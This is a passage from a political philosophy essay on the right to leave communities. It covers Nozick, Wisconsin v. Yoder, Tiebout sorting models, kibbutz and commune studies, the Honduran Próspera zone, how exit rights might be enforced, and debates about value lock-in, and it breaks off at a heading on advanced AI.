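The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* notes that John Stuart Mill defended the freedom to unite with others for people "of full age and not forced or deceived". Children don't meet this condition, since they didn't choose their families and can't set up a home elsewhere. A six-year-old whose parents mistreat her needs an adult to step in. But even a child with kind parents depends on them for whatever she would need to leave later.

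In his chapter on utopia, Nozick wrote that children must somehow be "informed of the range of alternatives in the world", but that a community might think it important to keep its young people from knowing about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. He didn't say who should inform children. The minimal state has no schools or inspectors, and informing children isn't one of its usual functions.

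*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) is the best-known legal case about this conflict. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to school after eighth grade because they thought high school would draw the children away from their religion and their farming communities. A court fined each father $5. The Supreme Court ruled that the law violated the fathers' freedom of religion. It said that one or two more years of school would add little for children preparing for Amish life, and that the Amish already taught them farming and housekeeping through practical work.

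Wisconsin had argued that some of these children would leave the Amish and find themselves badly prepared. The Court called this speculative because it saw no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members, or that those who left would become a burden on society. Neither answer is very convincing. High exit costs may explain a lack of departures, and a person can avoid becoming a burden and still have very few choices. Justice White agreed with the result but noted that some Amish children might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers. He thought the state had a legitimate interest in preparing them for such choices, but that the shortfall of a year or two was too small to matter.

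That seems the best argument for the decision. After eight years at school, the children could read, write and do arithmetic. If they had had no schooling, White's reasoning would probably have led to the opposite result. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a right to an open future, so parents shouldn't close off important options before the child is old enough to choose. But every upbringing closes some options. Parents who teach a child the violin for four hours a day leave less time for football, and a child who goes to an ordinary high school may lose the chance to feel at home in a monastery.

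A more modest standard would require children to learn enough to find out about other communities and support themselves in at least one. Parents could still teach their own faith as the truth. Communities would have to do more than Nozick's remark requires, because a girl who knows about a city but can't read its street signs or earn a wage there still can't live in it. The standard would also make some traditional communities smaller, and their members could fairly say that the common rules disadvantage them.

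Justice Douglas dissented in part because the Court had considered the parents' wishes and ignored the children's. Only one child, Frieda Yoder, had told the trial court that her own beliefs were against going to high school. Douglas would have decided her father's case, but he wanted to hear from the other children before deciding their parents' cases. Asking the children is clearly better than not asking, but a 14-year-old who has lived only among the Amish may know little about what she is turning down, so her answer has the same weakness as Meghan's verdict. More schooling might make her answer better informed, but she is being asked whether she should have more schooling.

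## What happens when people can choose their community

Nozick expected people's freedom to leave to filter out bad communities. In *Subversive Innovation*, Borders makes the stronger claim that utopias compete for members and so have to serve them to survive. For this to work, people would have to find the communities that suit them, and communities that treat people badly would have to improve or disappear, though either could happen without the other. Economists have studied a version of this question about towns since the 1950s.

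### Choosing a town by its taxes

A public good, such as street lighting, benefits everyone nearby whether or not they paid for it. The economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had argued that no market could determine how much of it to provide, because people who expect to pay according to how much they want it will claim to want less than they do. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that local services can be an exception, because people show what they want by choosing where to live, much as shoppers do by choosing what to buy. A family that moves to a suburb with good schools and high taxes has shown that it wants the schools enough to pay for them.

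Tiebout's model has seven assumptions:

- People move freely to the town that best fits their tastes, which don't change.
- They know how towns differ in taxes and services, and they act on it.
- There are many towns.
- Jobs don't tie anyone to a place. Tiebout suggests imagining that everybody lives on dividends.
- One town's services neither help nor harm another town.
- Each package of services has a best number of residents, at which it costs least per person.
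- Towns below that number try to attract people, towns above it try to lose them, and towns at it try to stay as they are.

A town has a best number of residents because some resource is limited. In Tiebout's example, a town of 13,000 people needs 500 yards of beach and has 600. Twice as many people would need 1,000 yards, so the town can't double in size. Anyone else who wants to live there has to find a similar town or accept a worse one. Tiebout points out that without such a limit, each person could be their own municipality, which would be a trivial solution to the problem.

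Each town in this model offers a fixed package, and the successful towns are those that happen to offer what enough people want. Competition can only make the package cheaper. Tiebout assumes that towns have to keep their costs as low as possible, and explains in a footnote that a city manager who sets higher taxes than similar towns will soon lose their job.

Tiebout also leaves out most of what Nozick's communities are for. He mentions that people want to live near "nice" neighbours, then sets this aside to concentrate on services. But a monk cares much more about the other monks than about the monastery's services. Tiebout also assumes that people live on dividends, so jobs don't restrict where they live. This doesn't fit a member of a commune, whose community is also her workplace.

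Even for towns, Tiebout's result is fragile. It resembles the first welfare theorem, which *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2007) describes as setting out the conditions under which competition makes private markets efficient, meaning that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. In *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures* (1981), the economist Truman Bewley built small counterexamples in which competing towns settle on an inefficient outcome or never settle at all. He could prove Tiebout's claim only under very restrictive assumptions, including that the cost of services rises in proportion to the number of residents and that there are at least as many towns as kinds of people. The theory therefore works best for services like school lunches, which are hardly public goods because every extra person needs another portion,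 and less well for services like street lighting.

Miller and Page (2007), in *Complexity in Social Worlds*, give a simple example in which people can choose their town but some remain dissatisfied. Two towns, each with three residents, hold annual picnics. In each town, two residents want green chile and one wants red, so the town votes for green. The two people who want red can't gain by moving, because the other town also serves green, so they stay and never get the meal they want.

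If one of them moved anyway, her new town would have two residents on each side, and a tied vote might go to red. The two who prefer green would then leave for the other town. All six would be content, but she has no reason to move first.

People might also keep moving between towns forever. Suppose a rich household and a poor one can each live in either of two towns, and both towns tax residents in proportion to income. The poor household wants to live with the rich one and benefit from its taxes, while the rich household wants to live alone, so one of them always wants to move.

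### Why a good voting rule can sort people badly

The picnic example has only one issue and six people. In *Political Institutions and Sorting in a Tiebout Model*, Kollman, Miller and Page (1997) used a computer to simulate many citizens, several towns and different ways of voting. In the version that Miller and Page describe, each town decides eleven yes-or-no questions, which makes 2,048 possible sets of policies. Each citizen has a random positive or negative weight for each question. The weights would lie between about −36 and +36, judging by the code for Schwabl's *Public Choice Tiebout Sorting*, a later extension that borrows its formula from the 1997 model. A citizen's happiness is the sum of their weights for the policies the town adopts. For example, someone who gives the picnic +30 and a smoking ban −20 gets 10 from a town with both and 30 from a town with only the picnic.

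In each round, the towns choose their policies and then everyone moves to the town they like best. After a fixed number of rounds, the program adds up everybody's happiness. The researchers compared referendums on every question with elections between parties, which adjust their platforms to win votes.

| Voting rule | Rank with one town | Rank with several towns |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum on each question | 1 | 4 |
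| Two parties, winner takes all | 2 | 3 |
| Several parties, policies blended by vote share | 3 | 2 |
| More than two parties, winner takes all | 4 | 1 |

When people can choose their community, the ranking of rules by how happy they make people reverses completely. Miller and Page report the ranking but not the size of the gaps, so it isn't clear how much happier the best rule makes people than the worst.

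Referendums work well in a single town because they immediately give the majority what it wants on each question. With several towns, this becomes a weakness, because policies stop changing after a few rounds and people stop wanting to move while their towns are still mixed, like those in the picnic example. Under party competition, many different platforms can win in a town whose residents disagree, so policies keep changing and people keep leaving. As the residents become more alike, the parties settle on what most of them want, and people stop moving.

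Miller and Page compare this sorting to annealing, in which a smith heats metal to loosen its atoms and then cools it slowly so that they line up better. The disorder has to be greatest when people are sorted worst, since constant disorder would be no better than none.

The result is interesting but not enough to justify redesigning a constitution, and the replication supports this caution.

Seagren (2015) rebuilt the simulation in *A Replication and Analysis of Tiebout Competition Using an Agent-Based Computational Model*. A draft on the same replication, *A model-to-model analysis of Tiebout competition and local politics*, reports that the results for one town hold up well when voters' preferences change, but the results for several towns are sensitive to such changes. It also reports little evidence that any of the alternative voting rules left voters more satisfied.

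The simulation also measures happiness only at the end and lets people move for free. A family that moves four times before finding the right town loses four sets of neighbours. Schwabl's extension is more realistic because it lets only people with enough money move, but he reports no results for it.

### Towns that fail people and keep them

People who move usually consider how the move will affect them, not everyone else. James Buchanan, an economist who studied clubs and public choice, saw mobility as a cause of inefficiency for this sort of reason, according to *The Distance between Buchanan's 'An Economic Theory of Clubs'* and Tiebout's theory. Penn (2004), in *Institutions and Sorting in a Model of Metropolitan Fragmentation*, likewise found that moves that benefit each mover can leave people worse off overall.

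When towns fund services through property taxes, people may not sort themselves into towns where everybody pays for what they want. Suppose a town's school costs $10,000 per household and the town funds it with a 1 percent tax on homes worth $1 million on average. A family that buys a $400,000 flat there pays $4,000 for the same school as everyone else, and the other residents cover the remaining $6,000. The poorer family may still be right to move, and someone who cares about equality may welcome the result. Calabrese, Epple and Romano (2011), in *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization*, fitted a model of this kind to realistic figures. They found that dividing a metropolitan area into many communities with property taxes wasted most or all of the possible gains, and could even cause a small average loss.

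Free movement can also leave a dishonest government in place. In a comment that Bryan Caplan published with *Absurdities of the Tiebout Model*, the economist David Friedman points out that land can't move. Suppose a plot rents for $12,000 a year and the council starts taking $3,000 a year from each household for itself. People leave until the rent falls to $9,000. A household then pays $12,000 in total, as it did before, and has no further reason to leave, so the council can keep taking the money indefinitely. The loss falls on the landowners, who can't escape it by selling because buyers will pay less for the land.

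Some evidence does support the argument for competition. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* accepts that most people know little about local taxes and services, but argues that a market needs only some well-informed customers. Its survey of more than 500 households suggests that a minority of informed movers may be enough to put pressure on towns, and everyone benefits if the towns respond by improving services for all. This works for a school or a road, but less well if leaders can find out who is likely to leave and treat only those people better.

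### Equal shares and the people who leave

Israeli kibbutzim provide a test of the claim in a setting much closer to Nozick's communities. Members traditionally owned property together, shared income equally whatever work they did, and were free to leave. An engineer could therefore earn more by moving to a city, while someone with few skills had good reason to stay.

The economist Ran Abramitzky studied who left and joined kibbutzim in *The Limits of Equality* (2008) and *The Effect of Redistribution on Migration* (2009), using Israeli census records that followed the same people from 1983 to 1995. More educated and skilled members were more likely to leave. People who joined from outside tended to have earned less than others with similar characteristics. Kibbutzim tried to limit this kind of entry by screening applicants and requiring trial periods.

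A member who left a kibbutz gave up the use of everything it owned, so a rich kibbutz was harder to leave than a poor one. Abramitzky found that wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer members and stayed more equal. Many kibbutzim fell deeply into debt in the 1980s, which made their common property worth less to their members.

Suppose a kibbutz has ten engineers who each produce 80 a year and ten bakers who each produce 40. If they share equally, everyone gets 60, and common property adds 25 each, for a total of 85. An engineer who could have a life worth 74 in the city will stay. If debt then reduces the value of the property to 10 each, staying is worth only 70, and the engineers leave. The bakers still produce 40 each, but they now split the property among ten people instead of twenty, which gives them 20 each and a total of 60.

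The kibbutz could instead give up equal sharing and pay the engineers 65 and the bakers 55. Including the property's value, the engineers would get 75 and stay, and the bakers would get 65, which is better than the 60 they would have if the engineers left. Most kibbutzim introduced differences in pay, beginning in the late 1990s. Abramitzky found that ideology also mattered, and more committed kibbutzim kept more equality.

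People's freedom to leave changed these communities and may well have saved some of them. Whether it improved them depends on what one wanted from a kibbutz. Members who thought equal pay was unfair got a better community, while those who had joined for the sake of equality lost what they had come for. The engineers' departure showed that some people could do better elsewhere, not that the kibbutz had treated anybody badly. This will usually be true of a community that gives its less productive members more than they would earn outside.

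### Which communes last

Nineteenth-century America had hundreds of communes, and most of them failed quickly. The anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 of them in *Religion and Intragroup Cooperation* (2000). Twenty years after their founding, 39 percent of the religious communes still existed, compared with 6 percent of the secular ones. If the risk had been the same every year, about 5 percent of the remaining religious communes and 13 percent of the remaining secular ones would have failed each year.

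Sosis and Eric Bressler looked for an explanation in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003). They collected records of what 83 communes demanded of their members, such as giving up alcohol, meat, sex, private possessions or contact with outsiders. They proposed that members signal commitment by accepting such demands. Someone who only wants free meals is unlikely to accept celibacy to get them, so a strict commune attracts committed people who can trust each other to work. Communes with more demands did last longer if they were religious, but not if they were secular.

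Some of these demands also make leaving harder. Requiring new members to hand over their savings keeps out people who aren't serious, but it leaves a member who changes her mind ten years later without money to start again. A ban on outside contact may strengthen friendships within the commune while cutting her off from anyone who could give her a place to stay. We therefore can't tell from a commune's survival alone whether its members stayed because they trusted each other or because they had nowhere else to go.

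The secular communes are some evidence that trapping people isn't the whole explanation, because the prospect of losing their savings should discourage atheists from leaving as much as believers. But the evidence is limited, because the count of demands treats giving up tobacco and giving up a house as equal, and communes that lasted longer had more time to make rules and leave records of them.

Anyone designing an archipelago has to decide how much people can take with them when they leave a community. If UniGov made every commune repay departing members what they had brought, leaving would be much easier, but some communes might no longer be able to keep their farms or tell committed applicants from casual ones. If it let communes keep everything, more of them would survive, but their survival would be weaker evidence that people wanted to be there. A deposit that the commune returned gradually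 might still give some indication of applicants' commitment without ruining people who left, though none of these studies tested one.

A community's survival also depends on things that have little to do with how its members feel. Suppose couples in a strict colony have six children each and half of the children leave, so the colony grows by half in each generation. In a gentler commune, couples have two children and only one child in ten leaves, so the commune shrinks by a tenth in each generation. If both start with 100 people, after five generations the colony has about 760 members and the commune about 59. Judging the two by size would favor the colony, even though half of its children leave. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today, but this is poor evidence that they were unhappy.

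### A new city under an old state

Communes could buy land and start, but a community that wants its own laws needs permission from a state, which can later withdraw it. The economist Paul Romer proposed in 2009 that poor countries set aside empty land for charter cities, new cities with different rules that people could choose to move to. Honduras tried a version of this. Its Supreme Court struck down the first law in 2012, and Congress then dismissed four of the judges. After changes to the constitution, a new law in 2013 allowed zones known as ZEDEs to have their own regulations, taxes and courts.

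Próspera, on the island of Roatán, is the best known of them. A US company founded it, and residents sign an agreement to live by its rules. Borders cites it as an example of innovation that offers people a way out of existing systems. People in the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock feared that the state would use the law to take their land for the zone, though the company promised not to expand that way. They had never chosen Próspera, and being free to stay out of it would have helped them little if it had taken over their village.

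Xiomara Castro became president in 2022 after promising to abolish the zones, and Congress voted unanimously that April to repeal the law. The company argued that Honduras had guaranteed its legal position for fifty years. In December 2022, it brought a claim for as much as $10.8 billion at the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, under a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. Honduras left the centre in 2024, but the case continued. In September 2024, the Honduran Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. In February 2025, the arbitration tribunal rejected the argument that the claim should be dismissed because the company had not gone to the Honduran courts first. Nasry Asfura, whose National Party had created the zones, became president in January 2026.

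Both sides can appeal to consent. The company and its residents relied on a law that guaranteed them stability, and Hondurans elected a government that had promised to repeal it. Arbitration doesn't settle which claim should count for more. The tribunal can award the company money, but it can't give residents the right to keep living under Próspera's rules. The zone could therefore close even if everyone in it wanted to stay. It could also survive because Honduras feared having to pay billions of dollars, whatever the residents thought of the zone.

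## What enforcing exit rights requires

Honduras had the power to close Próspera. Nozick and Alexander want a power above the communities for a different purpose, to force a community to let its members leave.

Suppose a gardener who used to work at a remote convent tells people in town that the abbess has locked up a nun, Agnes, for trying to leave. The authority responsible for protecting exit rights in every community has no evidence yet except the gardener's claim.

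### Getting one person out

The authority learns about Agnes only by luck, because a nun in a locked room can't get to an embassy to ask for help. It could rely on reports from people like the gardener, but a neighbour who wants the convent's land could invent a captive. It could instead send inspectors to every community once a year, but this would cost far more, and communities that have never held anyone captive would have to help pay. Inspections would also produce a list of who lives where, which would help the authority find Agnes but would also help a later government that wanted to arrest nuns.

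The inspectors then have to get in without the abbess's permission and without much warning, or she could move Agnes. The authority pays their wages, but the nuns are affected too, because strangers in the cloister disturb the seclusion they joined for. The inspectors might also see things that have nothing to do with Agnes, such as forbidden books. If they are allowed to act on whatever they find, a rumour about a captive becomes an excuse to search anyone. They could instead ask the abbess to bring Agnes to the gate, but they have never met Agnes and might be talking to another nun.

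Suppose the inspectors find the woman in the convent, and she says she wants to stay. She may mean it, or the abbess may have threatened her. The inspectors need the power to take her away for a few days, at the enforcing authority's expense, and talk to her alone. If they always accept her answer, the abbess can still keep her there with a frightening enough threat. But letting them overrule her because the convent has supposedly warped her mind would allow them to remove anyone whose religion they think unhealthy.

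In the 1970s, some American parents paid "deprogrammers" to seize their adult children from new religious movements and argue with them, often behind locked doors, until they gave up their beliefs. Some judges gave the parents temporary legal custody. In 1977, a California appeals court set aside such orders against five members of the Unification Church. Given this history, it seems better to accept Agnes's answer unless there is evidence of a threat, and to make sure she can contact the inspectors again.

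The abbess might instead admit that she locked Agnes up, and explain that Agnes had set fire to the barn. Nozick mentioned that the principles would be complicated for people who want to leave after committing an offence, or who would be abandoning their families. If the authority takes the abbess's word, any community can hold any member by accusing her of something. If it frees everyone who asks, people who have committed arson can escape punishment by leaving. One possible compromise is the rule in extradition treaties, under which states usually hand over a suspect only for something that is a crime in both countries. The convent could then hold Agnes for arson, which nearly every community punishes, but not for disobedience or for trying to leave. Somebody would still have to decide whether she had set the fire, so the authority would need judges as well as inspectors.

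If the abbess bars the gate, a few police officers can break it down. But if a walled city with its own army is holding Agnes, the authority needs a larger army. Taxpayers would fund it, and soldiers and residents would die in the fighting. If UniGov carried out its threat to burn the city, it might kill Agnes. It would also violate Nozick's side constraints, because most of the people in the city have done nothing to her. A blockade is slower and less bloody, but the city's rulers will probably be the last to go hungry. An authority allowed to use force to free captives could also invade any city by claiming that someone is held captive there.

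Moving Agnes is comparatively easy, although her escort needs permission to cross other communities' land. If people have to pay for their own journeys, the poor can't leave. If the convent has to pay, the abbess has another reason to hide Agnes. A common fund avoids both problems, but whoever runs it can decide where people go, or keep them in a hostel for months and claim it is for their own protection.

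Finally, Agnes needs somewhere to live. The authority can guarantee this only by forcing some community to admit her or by running a place of its own.

### How often inspectors would be wrong

Without the gardener, the authority might have found Agnes only by inspecting every community, and even good inspectors would then accuse many innocent ones. As an invented example, suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 communities hold captives, and that inspectors detect 90 percent of these but wrongly accuse 5 percent of the rest.

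The inspectors catch 90 of the 100 guilty communities, but they also accuse 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones. Only about 15 percent of their 585 accusations are correct. Innocent communities outnumber guilty ones 99 to 1, so even a 5 percent rate of false accusations produces more wrong findings than right ones.

The authority could send a second team, equally accurate and independent of the first, to the 585 accused communities, and act only where both teams agree. It could then send a third.

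| | Guilty communities accused | Innocent communities accused | Correct accusations | Guilty communities missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inspection | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| Two that agree | 81 | about 25 | 77% | 19 |
| Three that agree | about 73 | about 1 | 98% | about 27 |

The second check clears nearly all of the wrongly accused communities, though it also misses nine more guilty ones. It works this well only if the two teams make their mistakes independently. Suppose that half of the 495 wrongly accused communities are places like silent convents, where any inspector would mistake silence for fear. The second team will accuse all of those again, along with 5 percent of the other half. About 260 innocent communities will then still be accused, and only about 24 percent of the accusations will be correct. A second team from a different religious background might help more than one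 with the same training as the first.

Successful deterrence also makes accusations less reliable. If the fear of inspection reduced the number of guilty communities from 100 to 10, one round of visits would produce 9 correct accusations and about 500 false ones.

The authority could instead visit only communities that somebody has complained about. If it received complaints about 40 of the 100 guilty communities and 99 of the innocent ones, one inspection of each would give 36 correct accusations and about 5 false ones, so about 88 percent of the accusations would be correct. But it would never visit the other 60 guilty communities, which may well be the best at stopping messages from getting out.

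In Part I of his book, Nozick allowed a protective agency to stop outsiders from punishing its clients by unreliable methods. A method that is wrong 85 percent of the time is surely unreliable, so by his standard a single finding could justify another visit but not an attack.

### Leaving is a right and entering is not

International law already protects the right to leave. Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) says that everyone may leave any country, including their own, and return to their own. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) makes the freedom to leave binding on the states that ratify it. These states may restrict it by law where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. A government that wanted to stop its engineers from leaving would probably invoke national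 security, arguing that they knew military secrets.

Neither article gives people a general right to enter a country that isn't their own. Every state could obey both, and Agnes could still have nowhere to go. Refugees have more protection, because the Refugee Convention of 1951 forbids its members to send them back to places where they would face persecution. But a nun who has simply lost her faith may not qualify as a refugee.

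Hope and Ludlow discuss the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who fled Germany in 1933 and was officially stateless until she became an American citizen in 1951. She concluded that people need a "right to have rights", meaning a right to belong to some community, because their other rights are of little use if no community upholds them.

The difficulty of guaranteeing people a place depends on whom the guarantee covers. If each of the 100 guilty communities in the example held five people, the other 9,900 could easily take in all 500. Guaranteeing a place to everyone who would rather live elsewhere would be much harder. Sagar (2016) cites a survey-based estimate that 640 million adults worldwide would like to migrate, mainly to North America and Western Europe, and doubts that admitting so many people would be politically possible.

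Hope and Ludlow suggest that communities should consider applications fairly and perhaps support exiles and applicants financially. But a convent can consider a shopkeeper's application fairly and still reject it. If every community does the same, he has nowhere to go, so at least one place has to take everyone, as Alexander's capital does. Having one such place interferes less with other communities than making each accept a quota of strangers. Those communities would still have to help pay for it, or it might become so poor and crowded that people would rather stay where they were mistreated.

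### Attacks and polluted streams

Nozick's central authority would have duties even if nobody wanted to leave their community. He thought its major role would be to enforce the framework, for example by preventing communities from invading others and seizing their people or assets. It would also settle, "in some reasonable fashion", conflicts that communities couldn't resolve peacefully.

To stop invasions, the authority needs a standing army, which communities have to pay for even in peacetime. Its commanders might demand extra payment from the communities they protect, or arrive too late to help one they dislike. An authority that can protect communities from invasion therefore already has most of the force it would need to open the convent, and already poses most of the danger that comes with that force.

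Harms that cross borders require a court. If a tannery in the market town pollutes the convent's stream, the court has to establish where the pollution came from, estimate the damage and make the town pay. The loser could pay the court's costs, but a poor convent might then be afraid to complain.

It is harder to decide what counts as a harm. The town's bakers might say that the commune harms them by selling cheap bread. The abbess might say that the town harms the convent by telling novices about its dances. Hope and Ludlow think communities should be truthful with outsiders, since false information might lead people to leave. They admit it may be hard to tell misinformation from news that helps someone escape oppression, and they want communities to settle such disputes case by case. A court that accepted all these complaints could regulate bread prices and conversation everywhere. A court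 that accepted only complaints of physical damage would have much less power, but it would allow Alexander's cigarette billboard to stand just across the border.

### Who can stop the enforcer

An authority that can force any community to let its members leave could also tax a convent until it closed or make a commune sell its land. Nozick called the problem of controlling such an authority difficult and important, but said he had nothing special to add to what others had written about federations and checks and balances.

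Whether other communities could restrain the enforcing authority depends on how strong the strongest community is. Suppose that all communities together have 100 units of military strength, and that the stronger side always wins. If the strongest community has 2 units, an authority with 5 can force any community to let its members leave, and communities with more than 5 units between them could still defeat it by joining forces. But if the strongest community has 60 units, the authority needs more than 60. All the other communities together have only 40, so they couldn't stop the authority without help from the community it was meant to control.

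In general, let T be the communities' total strength, s the strength of the strongest one and E the strength of the authority. The authority can open the strongest community, and the others can restrain the authority without that community's help, only if

s < E < T − s

This is possible only if s is less than half of T. An archipelago of many small communities could therefore have an enforcer strong enough to enforce exit rights but too weak to rule everyone, while a world with one dominant community could not.

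Even in a world of small communities, this safeguard depends on the communities acting together. If the authority starts by closing one unpopular convent, the commune and the market town may prefer to stay out. By the time it moves against the town, the authority may have taken over enough communities to win.

Other restraints work earlier. Inspectors, judges and soldiers could belong to separate bodies, so that no single body could both accuse a community and attack it. Communities could lend soldiers to the authority for a year at a time and call them home if it misused them. But a guilty community could use either restraint to delay enforcement. A city that bribes the judges or persuades enough communities to withdraw their soldiers can keep holding Agnes.

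### Four arrangements and a city that refuses

The hardest case for any arrangement is a powerful community that stops cooperating. Suppose a city with 40 of the 100 units locks its gates and turns the inspectors away.

The blog post *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* (2026) argues for a single enforcer that does as little as possible. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The post says that the agency would lose credibility if activists used it to promote feminism or gay rights in Iran. It also warns that urgent problems help mandates grow, and criticises Franklin Roosevelt for using the Great Depression to expand the US government far beyond its original powers. One could reply that voters wanted many of the New Deal programmes.

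Protecting exit is a narrow mandate if it only means stopping communities from holding people against their will. But people may also need savings, schooling and somewhere to go before they can leave, so an ambitious enforcer could justify running pensions and schools under the same mandate. Alexander's UniGov already taxes people and teaches their children.

A narrow mandate also doesn't make the enforcer stronger. The post concedes that powerful nations can ignore the nuclear agency. Even North Korea, which is not a great power, expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A single enforcer would need more than 40 units to open the city in the example, and the remaining communities would have to hope that its mandate stayed narrow.

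In a federation, communities would choose who runs the central power and keep any powers they hadn't handed over to it. This answers the complaint that UniGov taxes people without representing them, but a federation can also help communities stop people from leaving. The US Constitution required states to hand back people who had escaped from slavery in other states. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required federal officials to help catch them, and paid the commissioners who heard these cases ten dollars for sending a person back and five for refusing.

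The city with 40 units could use its influence in the federation to weaken the exit rule, or it could threaten to secede. A right to secede would let communities escape the rule whenever they like, but without one the federation is itself something that nobody may leave. The federation could let a community secede only after everyone who wanted to leave it had left, but the city might refuse that condition too. A federation can defeat a powerful member, though with terrible loss of life. When the southern states seceded, the United States kept them in by fighting a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers and also ended slavery.

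Under mutual enforcement by treaty, communities promise to respect exit and to act together against any community that doesn't. The temporary alliances that Hope and Ludlow propose would work this way. Suppose that 50 communities trade with the city and that a boycott by 40 of them would make it let its residents leave. A community loses 10 by taking part, and if the boycott succeeds, each of the 50 gains 15 whether or not it took part. If exactly 39 others have joined, a community gains 5 overall by joining. If fewer have joined, it would lose 10 for nothing, and if 40 already have, it does better by staying out. The boycott can succeed, but every community would rather be one of the ten that keep trading.

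Hope and Ludlow expect isolation to work better against their online communities than against states, which control territory and natural resources. That may be true of small communities, but powerful ones often get their power from others' dependence on them, which makes them hard to isolate. A convent that imports its flour would be much easier to isolate than a city that sells flour to everyone. Treaties that rely on isolation might therefore secure the right to leave small communities but not powerful ones.

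East Germany broke such a treaty. It ratified the Covenant, which came into force in 1976, and kept the Berlin Wall for another thirteen years. Nobody could have invaded to open the Wall without risking a world war. In 1989, Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and West Germany, which regarded them as its own citizens, admitted them. This helped people leave, but much else was changing in the Soviet bloc at the time, so it doesn't show that other states' willingness to admit people will always be enough.

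Kukathas would give nobody the authority to supervise how communities live. Schliesser (2023) quotes him in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* as saying that our basic interest is in not having to embrace, "or become implicated in", ends we find repugnant. This suggests an objection to any common army. A pacifist whose taxes fund the army is implicated when it burns a city, and may find that as repugnant as anything the city does. But Agnes is also living a life that her conscience rejects, and she can't leave it. Kukathas's principle applies to both of them, but he can spare the pacifist only by leaving Agnes to rely on whatever help her neighbours choose to give.

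His arrangement avoids creating a central army that somebody could capture, but it does nothing to stop the city with 40 units from conquering its neighbours one at a time until it rules everyone. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), an earlier post in Schliesser's series, argues that people who value lasting cultural diversity should think about which institutions prevent empire.

None of the four arrangements can be relied on to free someone from a powerful city without a war. They differ more in how they would treat the convent. A single enforcer could open it most easily, but could also abuse it most easily. Under Kukathas's arrangement, the abbess would have little to fear from a central authority trying either to free members or to oppress the convent. A federation with separate inspectors and judges seems the best of the four for a world of small communities. Against the city,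 it may do more good by broadcasting information and promising a home to anyone who gets out than by threatening an attack it can't risk making.

### Making the rules permanent

The exit right also has to last, since communities may still be confining their members three hundred years from now. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody permanently abolishes the right, it has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century (0.99 to the 100th power). For an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be below about 1 in 14,000. No constitution has ever been nearly that secure. Anyone who wanted to preserve the right for that long would have to make it almost impossible to change.

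But MacAskill warns against this sort of thing in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He calls it value lock-in, which he defines, as quoted in Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, as an event that makes one value system, or set of value systems, persist for an extremely long time. One of his examples is a world government. Yet the free speech and fairly free migration he relies on to spread better ideas also need protection from people who would abolish them. MacAskill's lock-in paradox is that we may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

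A Happier World, a video series based partly on the book, accepts this paradox and would lock in values such as reason, reflection and empathy. Nozick similarly asked whether a permanently voluntary framework would rule out some choices in advance, the usual fault of utopians. He answered that "the framework should be fixed as voluntary", because this rule is general enough to leave room for many different lives and communities. He did not want to fix the framework's details or the form of its central authority. He suggested that different parts of a country could try slightly different frameworks and adjust them after seeing how the others worked.

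This greatly weakens the paradox, because a rule against locking gates excludes far fewer futures than a rule about how everyone must live. But before anyone can enforce the rule, somebody has to decide who counts as an adult, whether a debt can keep a person in a community, and how much evidence justifies breaking down a gate. If people in 1800 had settled those details forever, many of them would have let a husband decide where his wife lived. So the details have to be open to revision, but a hostile government could then abolish the right in practice by revising them, for example by raising the age at which people may leave to sixty.

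*Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023) discusses a way to deal with our ignorance of which institutions will be best. Instead of choosing a blueprint for the distant future, we could make institutions "better at getting better" by helping them experiment and learn. Regions could test exit rules in this way. If one region let indebted members leave immediately and another made them wait a year, other regions could see how each rule affected the members and the communities that had lent them money. Schmidt and Barrett also point out that institutions tend to reproduce themselves, and that bad ones can do so when the people who profit from them gain political power. A region that profited from keeping people in would therefore have little incentive to learn how to let them leave.

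Whether exit rights must be permanent also depends on what the rules are meant to lead to. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes viatopia as a waystation rather than a final destination, and compares it to the education of a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life but wants to keep her options open. On this view, the exit right might be needed only until people had found something better. But somebody would have to declare that they had, and a government that wanted to stop people from leaving would have a motive to declare it.

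Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, are less worried about lock-in. They argue that people who fear it underestimate how well markets and democratic government have steered liberal societies past predicted crises. If they are right, ordinary laws that voters can change might protect exit well enough. But those societies always had rivals that their citizens could compare them with and sometimes move to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a global government would have no competing states, and that its constitution could last for an extremely long time. People could still move from one community to another, but they would have no way to leave the authority that protected their right to move.

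Schliesser objects that MacAskill presumes to legislate for humanity without its consent, and that promoting "morally exploratory" values isn't the same as accepting deep moral disagreement, which would mean tolerating closed-minded people too. This is a good objection to making reason and reflection permanent public values, since a convent may have settled its moral questions centuries ago and not want to reopen them. It counts for much less against a permanent rule that the convent must let its members leave, because the nuns can go on believing what they believe now. The abbess may still object that she never agreed to the rule, but Agnes never agreed to stay locked in, and no rule about leaving can have the consent of both.

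## How advanced AI changes leaving and enforcement

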